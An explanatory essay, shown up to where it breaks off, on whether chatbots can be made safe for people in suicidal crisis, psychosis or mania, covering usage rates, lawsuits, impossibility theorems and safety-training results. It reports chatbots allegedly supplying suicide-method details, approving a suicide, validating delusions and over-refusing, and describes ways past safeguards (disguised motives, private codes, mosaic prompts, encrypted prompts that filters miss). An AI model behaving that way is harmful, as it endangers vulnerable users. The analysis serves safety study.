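# Can language-model chatbots be made safe for vulnerable users, or only kept to a low failure rate?

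## How chatbots meet people in crisis, and what counts as a failure

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. The most widely used chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to produce a fitting continuation of the text they receive. Companies offer these chatbots for general purposes such as writing, programming, schoolwork and search. People also use them to talk about grief, panic or a wish to die, and a bad reply can seriously harm some of those people.

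A vulnerable user is a person whose mental state, illness or age makes a bad chatbot reply more likely to cause serious harm. The term covers people in suicidal crisis, people with psychosis (a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions), people in a manic episode (abnormally high energy and confidence, often with little sleep) and people with eating disorders. It also covers children and teenagers with no diagnosis.

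*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, lists groups with a raised risk of suicide or suicide attempts, including young people, veterans, LGBTQ+ people and people with depression, bipolar disorder or schizophrenia. The best predictor, though, is whether a person has attempted suicide or self-harmed before. Most AI systems have no access to that history, so they have to infer risk from what the person types. Even clinicians who know the history are poor at predicting suicide. The primer quotes Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, who said that of every hundred people at high risk, three or four go on to die by suicide within a couple of years. A person can also move toward crisis and back within one conversation.

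People in crisis often turn to chatbots for ordinary reasons, such as their availability at any hour and apparent privacy. By some counts, more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment, and some avoid helplines because they fear that a call will end in involuntary hospitalization. Saltz and Leibowicz cite data suggesting that up to one in eight US adolescents have turned to chatbots for this kind of support. They acknowledge that the support may do real good, so a company that kept chatbots away from distressed people could deprive them of help.

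### How common these conversations are

The best-known figures come from *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which OpenAI published on October 27, 2025, and they cover only ChatGPT.

| What the conversation or message shows | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
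| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Out of every 10,000 people who use ChatGPT in a week, about 15 show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and about 7 show possible signs of psychosis or mania. In the petition addressed by San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), lawyers suing OpenAI cited the company's claim of over 700 million weekly users in August 2025. With that many users, the two groups would be roughly a million and half a million people a week. Some users appear in more than one category, so the two figures should not be added together.

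OpenAI warned that the estimates may change materially as its definitions, its methods and its users' behavior change. Because the conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the numbers considerably. To catch more real cases, OpenAI accepts some false positives, harmless cases flagged as risky, which could make an estimate too high. The user figure for suicide could also be too low, because it counts only explicit signs and leaves out users who only hinted. OpenAI gave no separate estimate for eating disorders. The figures can establish the order of magnitude of the base rate, the share of all users or conversations in which the risk is present, but probably not much more.

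### What counts as a failure

A failure is a reply or conversation in which the system contributes to serious harm or misses a clear need for help. The system can fail by doing the wrong thing (commission) or by leaving out the right thing (omission).

The most obvious failure of commission is supplying dangerous information. Saltz and Leibowicz cite the writer Django Ellenhorn, who has described getting forbidden answers from a chatbot while suicidal by disguising his reason for asking. A chatbot can also encourage self-harm. Zane Shamblin's family alleges that when he indicated to ChatGPT that it was time to end his life, it replied with an approving farewell. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reproduces part of the exchange. OpenAI is contesting the family's suit.

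Confirming a delusion is harder to spot, since the reply may look friendly and contain nothing forbidden. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of a user who says enthusiastically that they can drive around the clock, because two nights without sleep have shown them that they are invincible. OpenAI conceded that ChatGPT might miss the danger and reinforce the idea by exploring it with curiosity. It wanted ChatGPT to explain that sleep deprivation is dangerous and recommend rest. Confirming a delusion can also harm other people. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused OpenAI's request to dismiss the suit,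 ruling on a procedural point without testing the allegation.

Failures of omission include missing an indirect sign of risk. Clinicians listen for statements that never mention death, such as a person saying they are a burden on others or no longer belong anywhere. Suppose a user writes that their family would have an easier life without them, and the chatbot responds with tips for sharing the housework. That reply would be a failure even if every sentence in it were correct and helpful.

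The system can also withdraw from the person. One chatbot reply that Saltz and Leibowicz collected consists of an apology, a refusal and a web address. They argue that cutting off a conversation in a moment of crisis effectively abandons the user and may itself be harmful.

This last kind of failure makes the problem harder because a company can increase it while reducing another. A chatbot that refused every message about suicide would never give dangerous information in reply, but it would abandon everyone who sent one. A safety figure that covers only harmful content would not include that failure.

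Experts also don't always agree on which replies are bad. When OpenAI had clinicians rate replies in mental health conversations as desirable or undesirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Some of the disagreement presumably concerns tone or emphasis rather than mortal danger, but any count of failures still depends partly on who is judging.

Such counts also need a denominator, which could be replies, conversations, at-risk conversations or people. The choice can greatly change the failure rate. If a thousand of a million conversations involve a person at risk, and the chatbot fails in ten of those thousand and in no others, the failure rate is 0.001% of all conversations and 1% of at-risk conversations. Both rates are accurate, but only the second helps a family judge the danger to a suicidal relative.

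### The path of one message

Suppose someone types, "I'm a burden to everyone and I don't want to be here anymore." The company's software places a system prompt before that message. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions for the model, included in each conversation, and it may cover how to handle talk of self-harm. A business that builds an app on another company's model can write its own system prompt.

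The model then generates a reply. The reply depends heavily on safety training, meaning the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that teach a model how to respond to risky messages. OpenAI says that since early 2023 it has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and shift into supportive language.

A separate model, called a classifier or filter, may check the user's message, the chatbot's reply or both. If it labels the text as risky, it can trigger a block, a banner or a review. In August 2025, OpenAI said its classifier automatically blocks replies that go against the model's safety training, with stronger protections for minors and for people who are not logged in. Anthropic's classifier for suicide and self-harm brings up a banner with crisis resources.

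Detection can also set off a crisis protocol, a fixed set of steps such as showing a helpline, alerting a contact or passing the case to a person. In August 2025, ChatGPT's protocol referred users to the 988 line in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom and an online directory elsewhere. Human reviewers looked at conversations in which users planned to harm other people, but OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. Saltz and Leibowicz, writing in early 2026, knew of no company that connected a suicidal user directly to human support.

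These parts can fail together. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT's helpline referrals were built into the model's behavior, so the same breakdown in training that allows a dangerous answer could also remove the referral. Companies also arrange the parts differently. In Saltz and Leibowicz's comparison, when a message looks highly likely to concern suicide, Gemini redirects the user to crisis resources without continuing the conversation, while ChatGPT keeps talking and may offer grounding exercises, which direct a person's attention to their immediate surroundings. Meta publishes a classifier called Llama Guard, which outside developers can switch on or leave off, so some products may give the same message no special treatment.

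### The Raine case

In October 2024, a family sued Character.AI over a death. The issue drew much wider public attention on August 26, 2025, when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They claim wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Under strict liability, a manufacturer is responsible for harm caused by a defective product even if it took care.

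Raine started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon began discussing suicidal thoughts with it. According to Fortune (2025), his parents allege that it gave him information about methods, sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not, and helped him conceal an attempt. By their count, he mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times.

The parents also say that OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. According to the complaint, as quoted by Tech Policy Press, 181 of these scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. More than half of the flags were therefore weak, so the total overstates how much the software had detected, but the 23 are harder to dismiss. The parents argue that OpenAI could have stopped such conversations, since it already blocked requests for copyrighted material, and chose not to. If they are right, the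 system detected the risk but did too little about it.

OpenAI denies responsibility. In a November 2025 court filing, it called the death a tragedy but said the full chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, according to the company, the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and he had shown significant risk factors for years before using it. OpenAI also argued that he had misused the product and broken its terms of service, which prohibit asking for advice about self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing" and said Raine had used ChatGPT in the way its makers had programmed it to act. Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, adds that OpenAI accused the parents of quoting selectively from the chat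 logs, which remain under seal.

Both sides' numbers could be correct. A hundred referrals would mean that one safeguard worked many times, but would not show what the chatbot said in the replies between them. The teenager's history of suicidal thoughts is a serious argument about what caused the death, which a court may have to decide. It is much weaker evidence that the system did not fail, because a teenager with years of suicidal thoughts is the kind of user the safeguards exist to protect.

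The courts will not provide a quick answer. In February 2026 a San Francisco Superior Court judge joined the Raine case with eleven others, over the objection of Raine's father, and paused them all until a new judge could take over. By July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers expected 50 or more in litigation that could last years, according to Swift (2026) in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. On December 1, 2026 there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and the two sides were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product, which would be subject to strict liability, or a service, as OpenAI maintains. Eight state attorneys general had by then filed their own suits, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at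 OpenAI*.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that its top priority was "making sure ChatGPT doesn't make a hard moment worse." Taken literally, that is a promise to eliminate failures in every possible conversation. Two months later, the company reported a 65% to 80% cut in replies that fell short of its guidelines. That is how one describes a managed risk, where the company measures failures, reduces them and responds to them, and someone accepts the rate that remains. Can safety training, filters and crisis protocols eliminate these failures, or only make them rarer?

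## The argument that failures can be reduced but not eliminated

People who call a chatbot safe for someone in crisis may mean that its failures have been eliminated, that it is robust, or that its failures are managed. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the other two.

"Eliminated" means that no failure happens in any possible conversation, including those nobody has had yet, so a single failure refutes the claim. "Robust" means that the failure rate is low and stays low in long conversations, with unusual wording, in new versions of the model and among the most vulnerable groups. "Managed" means that the company's staff keep reducing failures and someone accepts the rest, so the term describes the company's work as much as the chatbot.

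A robust system can still fail. If a chatbot failed in one of every 100,000 at-risk conversations, and just as rarely when the user was a teenager, wrote in slang or had reached the two-hundredth message, it would still fail about ten times in a million at-risk conversations.

A managed system may not be robust. Suppose that long conversations make up 1% of all at-risk conversations, and that a chatbot fails in 5% of the long ones but only 0.05% of the others. Its overall failure rate would be about 0.1%. A company that tracks this figure and works to lower it is managing the risk, even though the failure rate in long conversations is a hundred times the rate in the others.

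In October 2025, OpenAI described its work as a cycle of defining the harm, measuring it, checking the definitions with outside experts, reducing the harm, and continuing to measure it. This describes managing the harm rather than eliminating it, and the company conceded that "in some rare cases" its model may not behave as intended in conversations about suicide.

Some developers have gone further and published individual failures. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of them work. They found three conversations about self-harm in which Ash gave no crisis resources. In one, the user wrote afterwards that the conversation had eased the urge to self-harm, so it is debatable whether that case was a failure. The audit is good evidence that the company looks for failures.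 If not giving crisis resources counts as a failure, the audit is also evidence that failures cannot be eliminated.

The general argument that failures cannot be eliminated has four premises. Chance plays a part in a chatbot's replies. Training covers only a sample of the conversations people could have. The same words can come from people with different intentions. And a popular chatbot has so many users that even a tiny failure rate affects many people. The premise about chance is probably the weakest.

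### Chance and coverage

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The standard formula for these probabilities never gives exactly zero, so every possible reply, including the most harmful, has some chance of appearing if no tokens are excluded from the draw.

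Even a low failure rate will probably produce some failures if a chatbot sends enough replies. If each reply has a probability p of being bad, and the replies are independent, the probability of at least one bad reply among n is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one in a million, the chance of at least one bad reply is 63% over a million replies and nearly 100% over ten million.

But "some chance" might mean one in a trillion trillion, which is too small to matter. Instead of sampling from all possible tokens, companies can also have the software always take the most probable one (greedy decoding) or discard the improbable ones before drawing (nucleus sampling). They can write some replies by hand, so that a hard stop always shows the same helpline message. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes the extreme case, in which a provider allows only outputs from a list approved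 in advance. No unexpected reply can then reach a user, but the model becomes much less useful.

I think this objection succeeds against the premise about chance, but it doesn't rescue elimination.

Removing randomness from a chatbot does not eliminate failures, because the system still has to match the right reply to every message. With greedy decoding, a chatbot that gives a bad reply to some message will give it every time. A hard stop works reliably once triggered, but the trigger is usually a classifier's guess about what the user means. The fixed message can also be the wrong one, as when a manic user who feels wonderful and wants help investing all his savings tonight is given a helpline number, which does little for him.

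No company could train or test a chatbot on more than a tiny fraction of the messages it could receive. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible messages of just 20 tokens, although the total number of possible messages is finite because chatbots limit the length of their input.

Most of those messages are gibberish, and a model can answer a sentence well even if it wasn't in the training data. A model that has learned to respond to "I don't want to be here anymore" will probably handle hundreds of paraphrases that no trainer wrote. This ability to generalize is the main reason safety training works. But it doesn't guarantee a good response to the next message, and people in distress can express themselves in very individual ways.

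One Ash user, for example, explained to the chatbot a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colors stood for the level of danger, with red meaning "about to do it." Stamatis and colleagues report that when the user later wrote only in the code, the safety classifier did not react, because nothing in the messages explicitly mentioned self-harm or suicide. No training set could have contained the code before the user invented it, so a safeguard could catch such a message only by keeping track of the earlier explanation.

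### The same sentence from two people

Suppose a person thinking about suicide and a nurse trying to protect a patient both ask a chatbot, "At what dose does this medicine become dangerous?" If the chatbot has only this sentence to go on, it cannot treat them differently, however capable it is.

A little algebra gives the cost of that ignorance. Let q be the share of senders who are at risk. Let M be the cost of a miss, where a person at risk gets the plain answer, and let F be the cost of a false alarm, where a nurse gets a cautious reply that withholds it. If the chatbot replies cautiously with probability a, the expected cost per sender is

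q(1 − a)M + (1 − q)aF.

The expected loss is a straight line in a, so it is lowest at one end. Answering everyone plainly gives an expected loss of qM, and being cautious with everyone gives (1 − q)F. No policy that depends only on the text can have an expected loss below the smaller of these two.

Suppose q is 1%, a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, and a miss does 200. Plain answers then do an average of 2 units of harm per sender and blanket caution does 0.99, so caution is the better policy, even though 99 of every 100 people who get the cautious reply did not need it.

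The result sets a minimum on the overall harm, but not on the number of misses. A company can reduce the misses on this sentence to zero by being cautious with everyone, but that harms the nurses and perhaps some of their patients.

Real chatbots usually have more than one sentence to go on, because they can use the earlier conversation and ask questions. Suppose the chatbot asks why the sender wants to know, and 80% of the people at risk answer in a way that suggests danger, compared with 5% of the nurses. The chatbot can then be cautious with anyone whose answer suggests danger and answer everyone else. The remaining misses contribute 0.01 × 0.2 × 200 = 0.4 units per sender, and the false alarms contribute 0.99 × 0.05 × 1, or about 0.05. The total is 0.45, less than half of what it was.

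So context does lower the minimum, but in this example the policy that relies on the question misses a fifth of the people at risk, while blanket caution misses none. If a miss counted as 1,000 units, the question would not help, because even among people who gave a reassuring answer, the remaining danger would outweigh the inconvenience to the nurses. The best policy would still be caution for everyone.

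The minimum harm reaches zero only if the extra information separates the two groups completely, or if one kind of error does no harm. Complete separation seems unlikely, because some people hide their reasons, as Django Ellenhorn did when he got forbidden answers while suicidal, and others may not recognize their own danger. Reducing the harm of a false alarm is more promising. A chatbot could direct every sender to a pharmacist or a professional reference work, and ask briefly and kindly how they are doing. This would delay the nurse by a minute or so, which is much less harmful than a flat refusal.

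### From rates to people

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026. If 0.15% of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, as the company estimated for ChatGPT in 2025, that is 1.8 million people a week. A chatbot that failed 1% of them would fail 18,000 people every week, and one that failed 0.01% would still fail 180.

This calculation combines a 2026 user count with a 2025 rate, so the results show only the rough scale. It counts a person as failed if a chatbot fails them at least once during the week, and most failures presumably do not end in a death.

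With 1.8 million people at risk each week, a year contains about 94 million person-weeks of risk. For failures to disappear in practice, with fewer than one expected a year, the company would need a failure rate below about one in 94 million person-weeks.

If an app had 10,000 weekly users and the same share of them were at risk, that would be 15 people a week. At the same failure rate of 0.01%, the app would fail one of them about every 13 years. Its makers could honestly report that they had never seen a failure, while a chatbot with the same rate and 1.2 billion weekly users would fail 180 people a week.

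More users also means more good replies, and many of those 1.8 million people would be in danger even without a chatbot. Both points matter a great deal in deciding what failure rate is acceptable, but they don't reduce the number of failures.

Stacking safeguards poses a more direct challenge to the argument. If three safeguards each miss 1% of cases independently, all three will miss the same case only once in a million, or about two people a week on the figures above. The weak point is the assumption that the safeguards fail independently. An indirect message can get past the model and the classifier for the same reason, and at OpenAI in 2025 the same breakdown in training could have both allowed a dangerous answer and removed the helpline referral.

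In the Ash audit, the chatbot acted as a second safeguard and made up for most of the classifier's errors, but not all. Clinicians confirmed 80 conversations about suicide or self-harm that the classifier had missed, and the chatbot gave crisis resources in 77 of them.

### What the impossibility results prove

Several groups of computer scientists have tried to prove that language models cannot be made completely safe. Their theorems are correct under their assumptions, but those assumptions describe conditions very different from those of a typical conversation with a person in crisis.

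Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied safety training. They treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one, which has a small weight α. Each sentence in a prompt that is more typical of the ill-behaved component increases that component's weight, much as a piece of evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis. Let β be the least that such a sentence adds on average, on a logarithmic scale. A prompt of about

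(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences can then make the whole model behave almost as badly as the ill-behaved component, where ε is the small gap that remains.

Because the required prompt length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, safety training that makes the ill-behaved component rarer adds little protection. For models in Meta's Llama family, Wolf and colleagues estimated log 1/α at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20 for the traits they tested. The ill-behaved component would then have a weight between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. Making it a thousand times rarer would lengthen the required prompt by less than two sentences. Greedy decoding and nucleus sampling do not help either, because the prompt shifts the model's probabilities as a whole.

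The theorem assumes that the two components are distinguishable, that the ill-behaved one stays ill-behaved whatever the prompt, and that the model's weights do not change during use. It does not apply to a behavior that training removes altogether. In the experiments, the researchers could not extract a real ill-behaved component, so they fine-tuned a second model to stand in for it and took their prompts from that model. They tested traits such as agreeableness and did not test replies to people in crisis.

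They also proved that a user who wants to bring out bad behavior has to write more in a conversation than in a single prompt. The model's own good replies become part of the text it continues, and they strengthen the well-behaved component.

A different theorem, from Glukhov and colleagues, applies to filters that block outputs because of what they mean. Suppose such a filter permits some outputs and forbids others. Pairing permitted texts with forbidden ones creates a code. A user who has the code could ask the model to replace a forbidden text with its permitted partner, then decode the result. Since the filter cannot detect whether the user has the code, it must forbid the partner too. The same reasoning applies to every permitted text, so a consistent filter has to allow everything or nothing.

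This proof works only if the model can reliably carry out the encoding and the user can reverse it. The paper also draws on Rice's theorem, the result that no general procedure can decide what an arbitrary program will do, but acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems with limited memory and text. Its most practical warning may be about what it calls mosaic prompts, where a user collects harmless pieces in separate conversations and assembles them into something harmful.

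*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines what a filter can do when it has less computing power than the model it protects. The main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but takes a set amount of computing time to solve. An attacker encrypts a harmful request so that solving the puzzle reveals the key, then uses the encrypted text in place of the random numbers that would normally determine the wording of an innocent prompt. The result looks like any other innocent prompt. The model has enough time to recover the hidden text, solve the puzzle and follow the request, but the filter does not.

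Ball and colleagues concede that the model in this proof is contrived, since someone has to build it to look for hidden puzzles. They prove that no efficient filter can protect every possible model, but not that filters fail on any particular chatbot. They also conclude that safety needs judgment inside the model, so their result is not an argument against safety training.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) works out the best possible trade-off between a model's reward (a score for how well its replies match what people want) and how far the model departs from its original version. In tests that included a safety dataset, the simple method of generating several replies and keeping the one with the highest score came close to this limit. However, the limit assumes a score that measures perfectly what people want, and companies have only approximations. A method could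 be nearly optimal by this measure and still have rare, serious failures.

### Whether the cryptographic assumptions still hold

The theorems about weak filters depend on the unproved assumption that certain computations are hard, and AI systems overturned one prominent assumption of that kind in 2026. One small part of the work by Ball and colleagues needs no unproved assumption. It shows that an attacker and a model that share a secret key can hide a single harmful prompt.

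Hiding many prompts with a short shared key requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, and secure cryptography is impossible without them, according to Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography* (2022). In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). *Cryptography from Lossy Reductions* had given conditions under which the hypothesis would imply a form of one-way function. Because the hypothesis is false, it can no longer be used to prove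 that one-way functions exist, but they may still exist. Russell Impagliazzo, who helped propose the hypothesis, expected no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside his field, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*.

The main theorem needs time-lock puzzles. Solving the best-known kind takes a long series of squarings with a number that is the product of two large primes, and anyone who can find the primes can skip the wait. In November 2026 a Google AI system improved the proven guarantee of how fast a computer can factor large numbers, which had stood since 1992. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) notes that existing methods already seemed to run about that fast and that the result does not break RSA, a widely used encryption system that relies on factoring being hard.

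Researchers have also built time-lock puzzles from learning with errors, a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on some structured versions of this problem. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, quotes the company's statement that the attack beats older methods only at key sizes much larger than anyone uses, and that the company's other papers made it more confident in unstructured lattices.

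On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency urged faster cryptographic upgrades because of a separate discovery that it has not described. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" from the recent advances. The cryptographic assumptions have therefore held so far, though they are less certain than in 2025. If they proved false, the proofs that depend on them would fail too, but that would not show that filters work.

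### What carries over to a person in distress

Most of these theorems assume an adversary, someone who tries to make the system misbehave. Some of the vulnerable users the safeguards should protect are adversaries in this technical sense, such as a suicidal person who invents a cover story to get dangerous information.

Users may also cause failures unintentionally, by writing the kind of text an attacker would use to cause them. For example, a manic user who writes page after page about a special mission could make an agreeable, encouraging continuation more likely. The mixture model of Wolf and colleagues offers a plausible mechanism for this, but it gives no estimate of how often it happens.

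The theorem about secret codes applies less directly, because it concerns a model's outputs, whereas the Ash user's symbols were in the user's own messages. In both cases, though, the user can decode text that the filter cannot. A safeguard that examines each conversation alone would also miss a pattern of harmless-looking questions spread across separate conversations, even if the user had no plan to evade a filter.

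The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, and people in crisis don't hide their messages in cryptography, so almost none of it applies to them. At most, it is a reason for caution about filters much simpler than the model they protect.

Showing that a bad conversation is possible also does not show that it is common. Eliminating failures means preventing them in every conversation that could occur, so one possible failure rules it out. Robustness depends on how often failures happen among real users, which none of these theorems establishes. A chatbot could be vulnerable to a prompt that nobody will ever write and still be very reliable for people in crisis.

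### A chatbot that refuses everything

The most extreme form of blanket caution is refusing every message, which is the "allow nothing" option in the theorem by Glukhov and colleagues. The chatbot would always give the same reply, so neither chance nor unusual wording could produce a dangerous answer, but it would fail by omission every time someone clearly needed help.

A company could improve this chatbot by adding a helpline number to the refusal. That would help some people who are openly suicidal. It would do little for someone who avoids helplines because they fear involuntary hospitalization, or for a person with a delusion who doesn't believe anything is wrong. The company could then write a second message for delusions, a third for mania and a fourth for eating disorders, and have clinicians approve every word.

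But now the software has to choose among the messages. To do that, it must work out from a few lines of text what is happening to the person who wrote them, and it will sometimes be wrong.

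## What safety training achieves

A trained model writes a new reply to each person instead of choosing from a fixed set of messages. Before training starts, someone has to decide what a good reply looks like.

### From a written guide to a trained model

OpenAI writes taxonomies, which are detailed guides to the signs of a sensitive conversation and to good and bad responses. Its mental health taxonomy covers psychosis and mania, along with weaker signs such as an isolated delusion. Another distinguishes healthy use of ChatGPT from an attachment that displaces a person's relationships or obligations.

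Clinicians turn the guide into examples. For its October 2025 update, OpenAI worked with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners, some of whom wrote ideal replies or rated the replies of different models. The company also published an example reply to a frightened user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply takes the fear seriously but says plainly that no aircraft can steal or insert thoughts. It then gives a grounding exercise, suggests talking to a friend or a professional, and offers to continue the conversation.

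Fine-tuning uses examples of this kind directly. Engineers give the model a message x and an ideal reply made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. They then adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss

−log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − …

The loss falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the ideal reply. The same weights produce every reply, so adjusting them for one message also changes the replies to similar messages. This is how the model generalizes beyond its training examples.

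In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and a grader scores them. For example, a user might write that they are a burden to everyone and don't want to be here anymore. The model might write four replies: tips for sharing the housework (score 0.1), an apology with a web address (0.3), a warm reply that never mentions suicide (0.6), and a warm reply that asks directly about suicidal thoughts (0.9). The average score is 0.475, so training makes the two warm replies more likely and the other two less likely. Repeating this over a very large number of messages changes how the model tends to reply.

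Training produces more replies than clinicians could read, so the grader is usually another model that imitates human ratings or applies written rules. Anthropic rewards appropriate replies during reinforcement learning and uses human preference data and expert guidance to decide what counts as appropriate, according to *Protecting the Wellbeing of Our Users* (2025). The method depends heavily on the grader. If the grader gave high marks to any reply with a helpline number, the chatbot would learn to add the number whether or not it helped.

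### Safe completions instead of refusals

Older safety training focused on whether the model should answer or refuse a request. That works badly when a nurse and a suicidal person send the same question about a medicine. OpenAI now uses safe completion, which aims to have the model give as much help as is safe. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 release* describes it as an attempt to balance helpfulness and safety.

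One simple way to reward replies that are both safe and helpful is to score each reply from 0 to 1 on both qualities and multiply the scores. A detailed answer about dangerous doses might get 0 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0. A flat refusal might get 1 and 0.1, for a reward of 0.1. A reply that directs the user to a pharmacist, explains what to do after an overdose and asks how they are doing might get 1 and 0.7, for a reward of 0.7. Because refusing earns little reward, training discourages the model from abandoning the user as well as from giving dangerous information.

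A model that tries to help within limits will sometimes overstep them, a risk that flat refusals don't carry. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September, reports that the model tended to refuse an explicit harmful request and then give related practical details. Most of these cases concerned illegal drugs, and a smaller share concerned eating disorders. Many of the replies discouraged the behavior, and Anthropic deliberately graded them strictly. In July, Anthropic had also found that Claude Opus 5 gave longer and more detailed replies than was desirable in some conversations about reducing harm.

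### OpenAI's October 2025 results

OpenAI tested its update in three ways. Automated graders scored the model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area, clinicians compared its replies with those of the older GPT-4o, and the company estimated how the update changed responses in real ChatGPT traffic.

| Area | Replies that complied with the guidelines, before and after (automated graders) | Undesired replies compared with GPT-4o (clinicians) | Replies that fell short in real traffic |
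|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% → 91% | 52% fewer (630 replies) | 65% fewer |
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% → 92% | 39% fewer (677 replies) | 65% fewer |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50% → 97% | 42% fewer (507 replies) | about 80% fewer |

In OpenAI's test, 9% of replies on suicide and self-harm still fell short. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic, so the 9% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails suicidal users.

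Converting the test score into a failure rate for at-risk conversations requires knowing how common such hard conversations are. Suppose the model fails 9% of hard conversations and 0.1% of the rest. If 2% of at-risk conversations are hard, it fails about 0.3% of them overall. If 20% are hard, it fails about 1.9%, more than six times as many. OpenAI's test does not show whether either figure is close to the true rate.

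The company's choice of conversations also complicates the comparison between versions. It built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models were handling badly. Suppose two models each fail 10% of at-risk conversations, but not the same ones. On a test made up of the first model's failures, the first would score terribly and the second would score well, although neither is safer. This effect may explain some of the rise from 27% to 92%.

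The other two kinds of evidence make it unlikely that selection explains the whole gain. Clinicians also preferred the new model, though by a smaller margin. They found about 52% fewer undesired replies from it than from GPT-4o on suicide and self-harm, and about 39% fewer on psychosis and mania. These figures don't contradict the automated scores, which compared the new model with an earlier version of GPT-5 instead. But they are a reason not to treat the jump to 92% as the size of the improvement.

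The estimate from real traffic is closest to what a user would experience, but it is a relative reduction with no published starting rate. A 65% cut could take the failure rate from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%. For suicide and self-harm, the 65% also includes the effect of other safeguards that OpenAI introduced at the time, so the reduction is not due to training alone.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports fewer failures in hard cases involving suicide and self-harm after an update to the model. The share of replies without disallowed content rose from 87.4% to 93.3% when users expressed an intention to harm themselves, and from 80.5% to 89.0% when the case involved instructions for self-harm. About one reply in nine in the second group still contained something the company's policy forbids. The measure covers only forbidden content, so a reply that was harmless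 but missed the person's distress could pass.

Later models have continued the trend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all its tests with difficult prompts. Astra improved significantly on conversations about self-harm or violence in which the danger is clear only when the messages are read together. OpenAI also built protections for users under 18 into the training, with some of the largest gains on eating disorders. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra became safer on harmful requests while refusing fewer harmless ones, so the improvement did not come simply from making the model more cautious. As in 2025, OpenAI selected the hardest cases and warned against reading the scores as failure rates in ordinary use.

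### Claude with and without its system prompt

Anthropic tests its models without a system prompt, as developers receive them through the API, the interface for building a model into other software. It also tests them with the system prompt of Claude.ai, its own chatbot service. Neither test includes the additional safeguards that the company applies after release.

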